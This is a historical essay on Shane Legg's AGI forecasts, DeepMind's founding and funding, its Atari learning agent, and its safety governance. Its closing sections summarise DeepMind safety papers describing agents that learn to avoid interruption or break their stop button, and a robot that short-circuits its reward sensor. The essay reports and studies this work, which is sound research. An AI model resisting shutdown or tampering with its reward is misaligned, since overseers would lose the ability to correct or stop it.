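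His first conclusion was therefore half right. Many groups were trying to build AGI by the early 2020s, though few of them used designs that a neuroscientist would call brain-like. The second came true almost exactly. OpenAI's early language models showed promise, and in 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built the company a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, enough for about $10^{18}$ low-precision operations per second. The models improved in public over several years, without the sudden appearance of superintelligence that Wood had feared.

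The warning about Friendly AI was correct. Companies could make their models behave better, mostly by training them on human or AI judgments of their answers, but they had no theory for showing that a much more capable system would be safe. MIRI (formerly SIAI) said in January 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that MIRI would put policy work first. Legg was more hopeful. In 2023 he told TIME that he saw a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the problem by 2028, and that the solution might seem quite obvious in hindsight. He meant getting powerful systems to behave as their makers intend, which is a weaker standard than the mathematical proof Yudkowsky had wanted.

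In his post of 31 December 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one system. The closest was Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, more than two years later than Legg had forecast. Gato was a single neural network that could hold a simple conversation, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

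### What "human level" came to mean

In 2009 Legg joked that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did. They would have had some grounds for doing so, because he had not said what would count as AGI. In the 2011 interview he himself called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

The thesis did contain a precise measure of intelligence, but that measure does not refer to people. It also depends on the choice of a reference machine, a weakness that Leike and Hutter exposed in 2015. By 2023 Legg was calling this an "unresolved part of the whole problem". He told Patel that the natural solution was to emphasise the kinds of environment people live in and take human intelligence as the reference point. He now used "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the range of mental tasks a typical person can, and possibly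 more.

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg called almost the same thing "minimal AGI". He set the bar there because a lower one would admit machines that fail at tasks people expect of each other, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one. He put "full AGI" above it, covering everything human minds have achieved, including new physical theories and great symphonies. He placed superintelligence beyond that, but admitted that every definition of it he had tried had significant problems.

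He also proposed a two-stage test. The machine first takes thousands of tasks for which testers know the typical human result, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team, which may inspect the machine's insides, spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If the team finds no such task, the machine is for practical purposes an AGI. This test is far stricter than an average score, under which a machine's brilliance at mathematics could make up for its inability to learn a new job. In December 2025 Legg said that AI systems had not yet reached AGI. He said they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, and at visual tasks such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away.

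That was the end of the year he had long named as the most likely. AGI's absence does not count heavily against his forecast, since the 2009 curve gave only a 43% chance of AGI by then. He told Fry that minimal AGI might take one to five years, and probably about two. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025) adds that he expected full AGI three to six years after that, which would be in the early 2030s. He had held to his date for sixteen years if "human level" in 2009 meant minimal AGI, but the date had slipped by several years if it meant full AGI.

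TIME reported in 2023 that Legg had yet to change his mind. His old probability curve provides a way to check this. Removing the years that have passed without AGI and scaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% gives the chance he would have stated later if nothing else had made him more or less optimistic. The table assumes that he was forecasting minimal AGI all along, and that "by 2028" includes the whole of that year, as he implied when he joked to Patel about people telling him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

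| Date of statement | Legg's estimate | The 2009 curve, updated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 35% |

Legg's 2023 forecast was almost identical to his 2009 forecast. Two years later he gave the same odds for the same date with much less time left, so he had in effect become more optimistic about the speed of progress.

Other people's forecasts had moved much further. Legg told TIME that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio once thought him "pretty crazy" for his date. In 2023, both began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all expected too little. Forecasters have often put human-level AI 15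 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Legg deserves credit for keeping his date fixed as it came closer. But even if minimal AGI arrives in 2027, one correct date can't show that he was justified in being 90% sure of an 18-year window in 2009, when he knew little about the field that disagreed with him.

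## How DeepMind was founded to build AGI

At the Gatsby Unit, Legg met Demis Hassabis, who also wanted to build AGI. Hassabis had come to neuroscience from chess and computer games. At 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. In his teens he programmed Theme Park, an amusement park simulation game that sold millions of copies, and in 1998 he started his own studio, Elixir. Its main project was a game that would simulate a whole country in revolution. Elixir released a much smaller version in 2003, to lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis closed the studio in 2005. That year he began a doctorate on memory and imagination at University College London (UCL).

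He says he chose the subject with AGI in mind. In August 2010 he said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* that it would have been "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". By then he was looking for investors in an AGI company, so he had a reason to present his career as a single plan. But he said this before anyone knew whether the plan would work, so it is better evidence than most of what people later wrote about him.

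### The lecture

According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he and Legg bonded over a lecture in 2009. Legg gave at least two talks that autumn that could be the one, the Halloween talk at Birkbeck College and another at the Gatsby Unit. In his December post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he mentions that he had recently spoken at the Gatsby Unit on "the singularity", the futurists' name for runaway progress by self-improving machines.

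Hassabis more likely heard the Gatsby talk of the two, because he worked in the building, but nobody has shown that he did. Neither Legg's post nor the report by Wood, who chaired the Birkbeck talk, lists who came. Which talk it was may not matter much, since Legg was presenting a similar mixture of ideas to audiences that autumn. The outline in *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009) covers the definition of intelligence, then AIXI, then whether AI designers can learn anything useful from the brain. Hassabis would have heard a theorist of machine intelligence who was becoming interested in neuroscience, his own field.

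Legg probably did not give Hassabis the idea of an AGI company. The journalist Hal Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, that by August 2010 Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to a conference where he hoped to meet an investor. If so, he was already looking for money in late summer 2009, before the Halloween talk and perhaps before the Gatsby one.

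### A company across the road from the university

Both men had university posts and could have tried to build an AGI group there. Neither seems to have written down at the time why they didn't, but funding was a likely reason. Legg had noted in his thesis that many funders would not pay for such work, and Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, remembers AI in 2010 as "a very unfashionable area". A professor who wanted ten people working on AGI would have had to persuade a sceptical committee every few years, while a company needed to persuade only one rich investor who believed in the goal.

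They also had some experience of companies. Hassabis had run Elixir for seven years, and Legg had worked for Goertzel's AI start-up, which collapsed in 2001. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* records that in August 2009 Legg proposed a kind of venture capital company for AGI teams. In the end they started one company with one research programme. The company moved into the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL.

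The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had no background in science. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and co-founded a conflict resolution consultancy. He knew Hassabis through his best friend, Hassabis's younger brother. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis pitched the company to him during a game of poker. One sentence in Hodson's article could mean that Hassabis met Suleyman at UCL, but the article also describes the two discussing grand simulations of society years earlier, when Hassabis was still at school.

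Accounts also differ on how equal the founders were. Hodson writes that Hassabis founded DeepMind and that Suleyman and Legg "joined as co-founders". In the abstract of his 2014 talk *From academia to industry*, Legg says that he left academia to co-found the company "along with" the other two. Either way, Legg had committed himself by the summer of 2010, when he and Hassabis went to San Francisco.

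### San Francisco, August 2010

SIAI organised the conference, the Singularity Summit, and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped fund it. Its speakers discussed AI, life extension and replacement bodies. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a forum post from soon afterwards, lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI" and Legg's as "Universal measures of intelligence".

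In his talk, Hassabis proposed building AGI by borrowing the brain's methods of processing information. He said, for example, that the brain seems to replay its experiences during sleep and extract general principles from them. He thought researchers had been wrong to try writing down all the rules of thought by hand or copying the brain's physical wiring. He compared copying the wiring to studying Microsoft Excel by taking the computer apart and watching its transistors.

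This rules out brain simulation, the route to AGI that Legg's thesis covers at greatest length. But Legg had already turned from copying the brain to borrowing its design in his talk at the Oxford Martin School five months earlier. By the summit the two agreed, and the talks don't show which of them had influenced the other.

Hodson calls Hassabis's lecture an alibi for getting a minute with Thiel. Mallaby gives a fuller account in a 2026 public interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he talked about how the game depends on the balance between the bishop and the knight, and didn't mention the company. Thiel was intrigued and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company. Mallaby's account probably comes from Hassabis himself, since Mallaby interviewed him at length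 and Hodson could not get an interview.

Some later accounts credit Yudkowsky with introducing the founders to Thiel, and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded. Yudkowsky could have made the introduction before the conversation about chess, so both versions could be true. Legg is the obvious link between Yudkowsky and the founders. SIAI had awarded him its $10,000 prize two years earlier, he had argued with Yudkowsky online, and SIAI had now given him a place on its programme. If Hassabis really did need a year to get an invitation, it probably helped that Legg already knew the hosts.

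According to Hodson, the company had a name by then, and Hassabis's opening slide had a blue swirl and the word "DeepMind" in the corner. The founders registered the company in September and officially launched it on 15 November 2010.

### The first investors

Hodson writes that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Mallaby says Thiel paid $2 million for half of the company. Their figures for Thiel's investment differ mostly because of the currency, since £1.4 million was about $2.2 million at the exchange rate of late 2010.

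The rest is harder to reconcile. Mallaby says that Hassabis had no alternative because nobody else was crazy enough to invest, but by Hodson's figures someone else contributed £600,000. Hodson reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000% when Google bought the company for $600 million in 2014. On $2.2 million that comes to about $112 million, or 19% of the price, while half of the company would have brought $300 million. So if Thiel did start with half, later investors must have diluted his share heavily.

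Thiel's own firm, Founders Fund, also needed persuading. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) credits Thiel's partner Luke Nosek, who championed the deal when most investors considered AI a dead end. Mallaby says the partners kept asking what the product was, and Hassabis answered that he was working on the biggest invention in the history of humanity and could hardly be expected to name a product. They eventually lost patience and stopped investing. If a researcher cost £100,000 a year, including a desk and a computer, two million pounds would have paid for ten researchers for two years.

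Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was an early financial supporter of DeepMind and a board member, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. He is often listed among its first investors, but in a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a writer who appears to be Tallinn says that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake would have been worth about $6 million at the sale. His board seat mattered more than his money, and he was one of several backers who worried about what AGI might do.

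Legg's abstract also names Elon Musk as an investor. According to Mallaby, Musk told Hassabis that his rocket company was the most important project in the world, because people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

### "Solve intelligence"

DeepMind's best-known mission statement is to first solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson says the wording was the same in 2010 as in 2019. In June 2026, Hassabis recalled the 2010 pitch in the same words at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Both accounts are later recollections. The phrase was appearing in press interviews by the end of 2014, after the sale to Google, but a dated use from the first three years is hard to find. The surviving descriptions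 vary quite a lot.

| Date | How the founders or the company described the aim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | A "new approach to AGI" that combines systems neuroscience and machine learning | Title of Hassabis's talk |
| January 2014 | General-purpose learning algorithms, with first uses in simulations, e-commerce and games | Company website |
| 2014 | Artificial agents with general intelligence | Legg, looking back |
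| December 2019 | "Understanding and recreating intelligence itself" to answer the world's biggest questions | Hassabis, looking back |
| June 2026 | "Step one: Solve intelligence" | Hassabis, recalling the 2010 pitch |

The 2019 entry counts against Hodson's claim that the wording never changed. Hassabis published it nine months after Hodson's article, and it states what he presented as the company's mission since the beginning, but it doesn't contain the slogan "solve intelligence". The founders may well have used that phrase with Thiel in 2010. The older evidence supports the goal rather than this wording, since Hassabis had "AGI" in the title of a public lecture before the company legally existed.

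To "solve" intelligence could mean to understand it or to build it, and the founders wanted to do both. They used "AGI" to mean software that would learn for itself to do many different things. They expected to find the principles of intelligence partly in the brain, and expected working software to show that they had understood them.

They were more careful in front of other audiences. Hodson describes Hassabis hesitating on stage before saying "AGI", even though the audience had paid to hear about it. When Google bought the company, its website mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Hassabis had also sketched a business plan in which games would pay for the research. He knew how to make games, and the plan was a sensible one to show people who asked about revenue, but it wasn't why he had started the company.

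It is less certain what the founders told investors about safety. The exchange about Mars is the most explicit warning on record, but it became public only years later, after the sale to Google. Hassabis also told Mallaby that he liked the first office because it was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made DeepMind "the new Manhattan Project". As Mallaby tells it, this was mostly a boast about DeepMind's importance. Still, an early investor could have learned about the risks from Legg's public statements. His thesis, which was free to download, ended with a warning, and in June 2011, when the company was less than a year old, he said in an interview that AI was the greatest danger of the century.

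Thiel was not especially worried. At the 2009 summit, he had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive.

### An intelligence test made of random programs

Legg's talk at the summit was about universal measures of intelligence, and in 2011 he tried to turn his own measure into a working test. He wrote *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* with Joel Veness of the University of Alberta, who had led the work on MC-AIXI, the scaled-down version of AIXI. The paper is the clearest example of Legg continuing his Lugano research after co-founding DeepMind.

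Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and weights each one by the length of its shortest program, which no general method can find. Legg and Veness sidestepped both problems by sampling. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, let each one act as an environment that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and took the average:

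$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) := \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $N$ is the number of programs in the sample, $p_i$ is one of those programs, and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the agent's average reward from $p_i$ over a limited number of turns.

The formula contains no weights because shorter programs are already sampled more often. If coin flips produce the program, a particular 8-bit program comes up once in 256 tries on average and a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024, so the shorter one counts four times as much in the average. Programs that get stuck in a loop are a problem for any such test, so Legg and Veness cut them off after a fixed number of steps.

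They tried the test on several agents, including one that acted at random, some standard reinforcement learners and MC-AIXI. The scores were roughly in the order a researcher would expect, with the random agent at the bottom and MC-AIXI at the top. That is encouraging, but the test still depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Most short random programs also make very dull environments, so an agent could do well on them and still be unable to interpret a photograph.

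DeepMind needed to know whether its agents were becoming more general, and this test was meant to measure that. The company's first famous result instead used old computer games, which are closer to the problems people care about and which an investor can watch.

### Seven Atari games

In December 2013, seven DeepMind researchers released *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Volodymyr Mnih was the first author, and Legg was not a coauthor. The paper describes a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, from the screen image and the score. The researchers did not give it the rules or identify the objects on the screen.

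The program is a neural network that estimates the future reward, $Q$, that each action the game allows will bring. Its input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and turned grey. It needs several frames because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$. To discover new tactics, it makes all its moves at random at first, and a tenth of them at random after the first million frames.

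It learns by a method called Q-learning, a relative of the temporal difference learning that Legg had admired in the brain. After each action $a$ it computes the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\text{next}, a') - Q(\text{now}, a)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount for delay, and $a'$ runs over the actions available next. Suppose the agent moves its paddle in Breakout, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. The network had valued the move at 4, it values the best next move at 4 as well, and the discount is 0.9. The new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, so the error is 0.6, and the program adjusts the network's weights a little to raise its value for that move.

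Earlier researchers had often found that combining Q-learning with a neural network was unstable. One reason is that successive frames look almost identical, so the network learns too much from recent events. DeepMind's program stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them. This technique, called experience replay, mixes old situations with new ones. DeepMind's researchers also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work for games with very different scoring, but it meant the agent couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

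They used the same network design and learning settings for all seven games, except that in Space Invaders the agent looked at every third frame instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible. The first three columns of figures give the paper's scores. The last gives the agent's improvement over random play as a percentage of the human expert's improvement.

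| Game | Random play | DeepMind's agent | Human expert | Agent's gain as a share of the human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The agent beat the human expert in three games and every earlier learning method in six. The exception was again Space Invaders, where a neural network that other researchers had evolved scored higher. The paper describes the agent as close to human level in Beam Rider, which overstates its result of 53%. The agent did worst in games that reward planning well ahead. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine has to surface for air, but the benefit comes much later.

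These numbers also show why generality is awkward to measure. The last column averages 143%, which is above human level, even though the agent lost to the human in four of the seven games. Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the total. Capping each game at 100% lowers the average to 54%. Legg's measure has a similar cap, because it allows at most 1 unit of reward in any environment.

In June 2011 Legg had described a sign that human-level AI was near: a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw sensory input and carry its understanding from one to another. The Atari program met only one part of this, so by Legg's own description AGI was not yet close. The program learned from pixels, but seven games for a single console are a narrow range by most standards, and it carried nothing over between them. The researchers trained a new network for each game, so an agent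 that had mastered Pong started Breakout knowing nothing, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle.

The resemblance is still too strong to be an accident. Legg was running DeepMind with Hassabis when he gave that answer, and he may have been describing their plans.

### How much came from universal AI

Hutter's theory uses an agent that takes actions and collects rewards, an idea he took from reinforcement learning, where it was standard. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook describes it, and the neuroscientists at the Gatsby Unit used it routinely, so DeepMind would have thought in these terms even if Hutter had never developed AIXI.

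The algorithm draws even less on the theory. AIXI predicts what the environment will do and searches possible futures for the best plan, whereas the Atari agent has no model of the game and never looks ahead. It only learns from experience how well actions turn out. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan, later Legg's boss at the Gatsby Unit, published a proof that it works in simple cases. Around the same time, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to play backgammon at close to championship level. The paper cites Watkins, Dayan and Tesauro, but not Hutter or Legg.

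MC-AIXI shows how far apart the two approaches were. In 2009 it could already learn several games with one program that didn't know the rules, which was what made the Atari result striking. It played paper-scissors-rock and a simplified poker, as well as the mazes and Pac-Man that Legg had shown at Birkbeck. But in Pac-Man it received only 16 bits of information at each step, such as whether there was a wall beside it or a ghost in its line of sight, while the Atari network received 28,224 numbers. MC-AIXI's way of modelling the world could not have handled a screen. Neural networks could, but they came from a different branch of AI.

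There is a stronger case that universal AI shaped how DeepMind judged success. Adjusting the program to Breakout would have helped it score higher in that game, but the DeepMind team wanted to show that one method worked in many environments, which is how Legg's thesis defines intelligence. Legg told Patel in 2023 that his work on the measure had "clarified the nature of intelligence" for him in this respect. Earlier papers support his recollection. The games ran on the Arcade Learning Environment, software for testing general agents that Veness and other researchers in Alberta had released in 2012. The introduction to their paper cites Hutter's book and Legg's thesis among the attempts to make general AI precise. In 2015 DeepMind published an extended version of the Atari work in *Nature*, with 49 games. Legg and Veness were both authors this time, and the paper cites Legg and Hutter's definition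 of intelligence when it explains its goal.

Researchers outside Lugano had the same idea, and since 2005 they had been holding competitions for programs that play games they have never seen before. Hassabis had his own reasons to choose games, which he had played and designed since childhood. Hodson writes that games suit a learning machine because they are self-contained, they can run faster than real life, and mistakes do no harm.

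DeepMind also drew researchers from Lugano. Two of the seven authors, Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, had been Legg's colleagues at IDSIA. So had Tom Schaul, who was publishing with DeepMind by 2015. A founder who knew good researchers was an asset to a small company with an unfashionable goal. Graves and Wierstra had worked with Schmidhuber on neural networks and learning algorithms, while Legg's subject was Hutter's theory. The two brought to London the part of IDSIA's research that Legg's thesis hardly discusses. Laurent Orseau, who worked on variants of AIXI, had joined DeepMind by 2016, too late to have shaped its early direction.

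The case for the influence of Hassabis's neuroscience has a similar weakness. Experience replay resembles the idea he had presented in San Francisco, that the brain learns by replaying the day's events during sleep, and the *Nature* paper calls the technique "biologically inspired". But the 2013 paper credits it to Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist who had used it to train simulated robots about twenty years earlier. Hassabis may have recognised its importance because of what he knew about the hippocampus, but the engineers did not first get it from neuroscience. Legg's 2014 abstract describes the founding vision as machine learning plus systems neuroscience and leaves out universal AI. The Atari program suggests that machine learning contributed the most.

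David Silver, the paper's third author, had links to all three traditions. He was a friend of Hassabis from Cambridge and had founded Elixir with him. He then studied reinforcement learning under Sutton in Alberta, and while there helped Veness and Hutter build MC-AIXI.

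## What DeepMind promised and did about safety

The claim that DeepMind had safety in view from the start can mean that its founders believed AI was dangerous, signed agreements limiting what the company or its owner could do, or paid researchers to work on the problem. The evidence for each starts at a different date. Legg's belief is on record from 2008, two years before the company existed. The agreements date from the sale to Google, which the companies negotiated in 2013 and announced in January 2014. Legg puts the first safety hire at "2013 or so", and the company's first well-known safety paper came out in 2016.

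### What the founders believed

Legg left the clearest record of his views on safety, from the warning in his thesis to his 2011 interview. There is no equally explicit public record from Hassabis in those years, because his remarks about Mars and the Manhattan Project became public only much later.

In January 2015 all three founders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Signing it is weak evidence of concern about safety, because the letter was mild and thousands of people signed it. Hassabis and Legg went much further in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

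Suleyman sounded different in a talk around mid-2015, quoted in Business Insider's *Google*, where he said of AI, "We are building it to empower humanity, not destroy us." One of his slides called AI "hugely powerful" but presented it as something people could control. Yet according to *Book review*, a LessWrong article about Mallaby's biography, he was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on an ethics and safety board. These positions are consistent if he worried mainly about who would control the technology, since a board can help with that even if the machine never acts against its owners' wishes.

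### The terms of the sale

On the day news of the sale broke, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, citing two people familiar with the deal. Popular Science described the board as a condition of the sale in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, but said it had no idea what that meant. Ten days later, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was "so worried about" that it had insisted on one.

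The other condition was that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in January 2015 that Google had agreed to this. He said so a year after the sale, while working for Google, so his statement is good evidence that the founders had obtained the promise, though it does not show how they could enforce it.

The strongest account of the legal position came five years later, when Hodson reported that the companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the year before the acquisition, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created. Hodson's source called this solid legal backing. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership neither company had announced.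 DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

If that account is right, DeepMind had a binding contract, but it had very little effect before AGI arrived. Google could use the company's existing systems as it liked, subject to the promise about the military. Somebody would also have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and Legg spent years trying to find a good test for that. An owner that disagreed could say that the system was not yet AGI and so the board's role had not begun.

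Enforcement was also difficult because Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. That makes it hard for a subsidiary to take its parent to court. DeepMind also needed Google's money. Hodson reports that it lost £282 million in 2017, after billing other companies in the group £54 million and spending £200 million on staff. The founders had some bargaining power, because many researchers were loyal to Hassabis and might have left with him, but no contract guaranteed it.

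Voluntary oversight could be short-lived, as it was in DeepMind's health division. Suleyman's team built Streams, an app meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work used medical records, he created an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and moved the Streams team into it. The panel, which had been set up to oversee a DeepMind project, soon closed.

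The promise about the military lasted longer, at least on paper. In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, after employees had protested against a Pentagon contract. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to TIME. Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis signed with James Manyika. Google was free to change the principles because they were company policy. The term in the sale contract may have been legally binding, but neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the term lapsed or covered only what DeepMind had built by a certain date.

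### One meeting

The ethics board that journalists had heard about met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk attended, along with Google's Larry Page and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk left thinking the board was worthless.

Four months later Musk, Hoffman and others announced OpenAI, a laboratory with the same goal as DeepMind. The board meant to oversee DeepMind had therefore included two future backers of a competitor. This gave Google an obvious reason not to try such a board again, though critics had as clear a reason to think Google had never wanted oversight.

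This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's report of a board that held legal control in 2019. There were most likely two bodies: an advisory one with outside members, which collapsed, and a contractual one, which had nothing to do until AGI existed. Hodson's anonymous sources may also have overstated the contractual body's powers.

### The attempt to become independent

After the meeting at SpaceX, the founders tried for about six years to change who controlled the company. Parmy Olson reported the negotiations in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 and at greater length in her book *Supremacy* (2024). The founders argued that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build.

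When Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind's founders hoped DeepMind would become a separate company within the group. Later they preferred what they called a "global interest company". They considered making it a British company limited by guarantee, a legal form used by many charities and clubs. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and its constitution can require it to pursue a stated purpose. DeepMind's directors would have included respected outsiders, and Google would have kept paying for the research in return for the right to use it.

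This would have dealt with the weakness in the 2014 terms, because Google would no longer have owned the company and so could not have dismissed its directors. Google could still have stopped paying, and DeepMind, which spent hundreds of millions of pounds a year, could not have operated for long without its only large customer. The founders were also asking Google to give up a company it had bought and supported ever since, in exchange for a licence to use work it already owned.

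Google ended the talks, and in April 2021 Hassabis told the staff that DeepMind would stay as it was. Olson reported that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review its work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. This gave him more influence over Google's AI than he had ever had, but left DeepMind less separate from Google than at any time since the sale.

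### The first safety researchers

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Legg said that it had been very hard to hire anyone to work on AGI safety in DeepMind's early days. The first person to accept had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time, because dropping all other research might have damaged his career. In the same answer, Legg said that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group", which doesn't quite fit his account of starting with one part-time researcher.

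There is little reason to doubt the rest of what he said. He was recalling events from ten years earlier, but the account is not especially flattering, and it agrees with what he had said in 2011 about the subject being on the fringe. The team became visible in 2016, when DeepMind hired Jan Leike, who had just finished a doctorate under Hutter, and Victoria Krakovna, a statistician who had helped found the Future of Life Institute. Legg led the safety work and coauthored three of its four best-known early papers.

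### An agent that does not mind interruption

An agent that adds up future rewards has a reason to disable its off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether the agent's designers could remove that reason.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it gets a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed trip, 0 for an interrupted one, and 0.6 for sorting. A robot that learns from its average results will value going out at 0.5 and stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes. If the robot could reach the stop button, it would have a reason to break the button.

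Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agent, values a situation by the best action available next, even if the agent does something else. If an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with "go back inside", the estimate does not change, and the robot keeps valuing the trip at 1. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the interruptions and the robot learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible by their definition, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

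"Safely interruptible" means that the agent's behaviour converges to what would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. To get there, the agent has to keep trying every action, which is difficult if people stop it almost every time. The proof balances the two. On the $n$th visit to a situation, let the chance of interruption and the chance that an uninterrupted agent experiments be

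$$\theta_n = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \varepsilon_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The chance of an experiment that nobody interrupts is then $(1-\theta_n)\,\varepsilon_n = 1/n$. On the hundredth visit, people interrupt the agent 90% of the time and it experiments freely 1% of the time. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ grows without limit, so the agent will try everything infinitely often. But the sum grows very slowly. The agent can expect about 10 free experiments in its first 10,000 visits and only 19 in its first 100 million.

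The paper also extends the result to an uncomputable AIXI-type agent that explores enough, in deterministic computable environments. This extension does need universal AI theory.

The guarantee has two practical gaps. It applies only after unlimited experience, so the agent might still break the button while experimenting in its first few thousand attempts. It also makes the agent indifferent to the button, which gives it no reason to keep the button working. A robot trained this way will drive over the button's cable if that is the shortest route to the boxes.

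### Rewards that cannot be trusted

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg studied agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. One of their examples, which has the same fault as Omohundro's chess robot, is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

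The model gives each state of the world a true reward and an observed reward, which agree unless the state is corrupt. The agent sees only the observed reward. The team measured failure by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected.

Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee low regret. Suppose state A is truly worth 1 and state B is worth 0 in one possible world, and the values are reversed in another. Corruption can make the two worlds look identical to the agent. If it spends a fraction $p$ of its time in A, its average regret is $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, so its regret is at least a half in one of them. A more intelligent agent does no better, because it never receives any information that distinguishes the two worlds.

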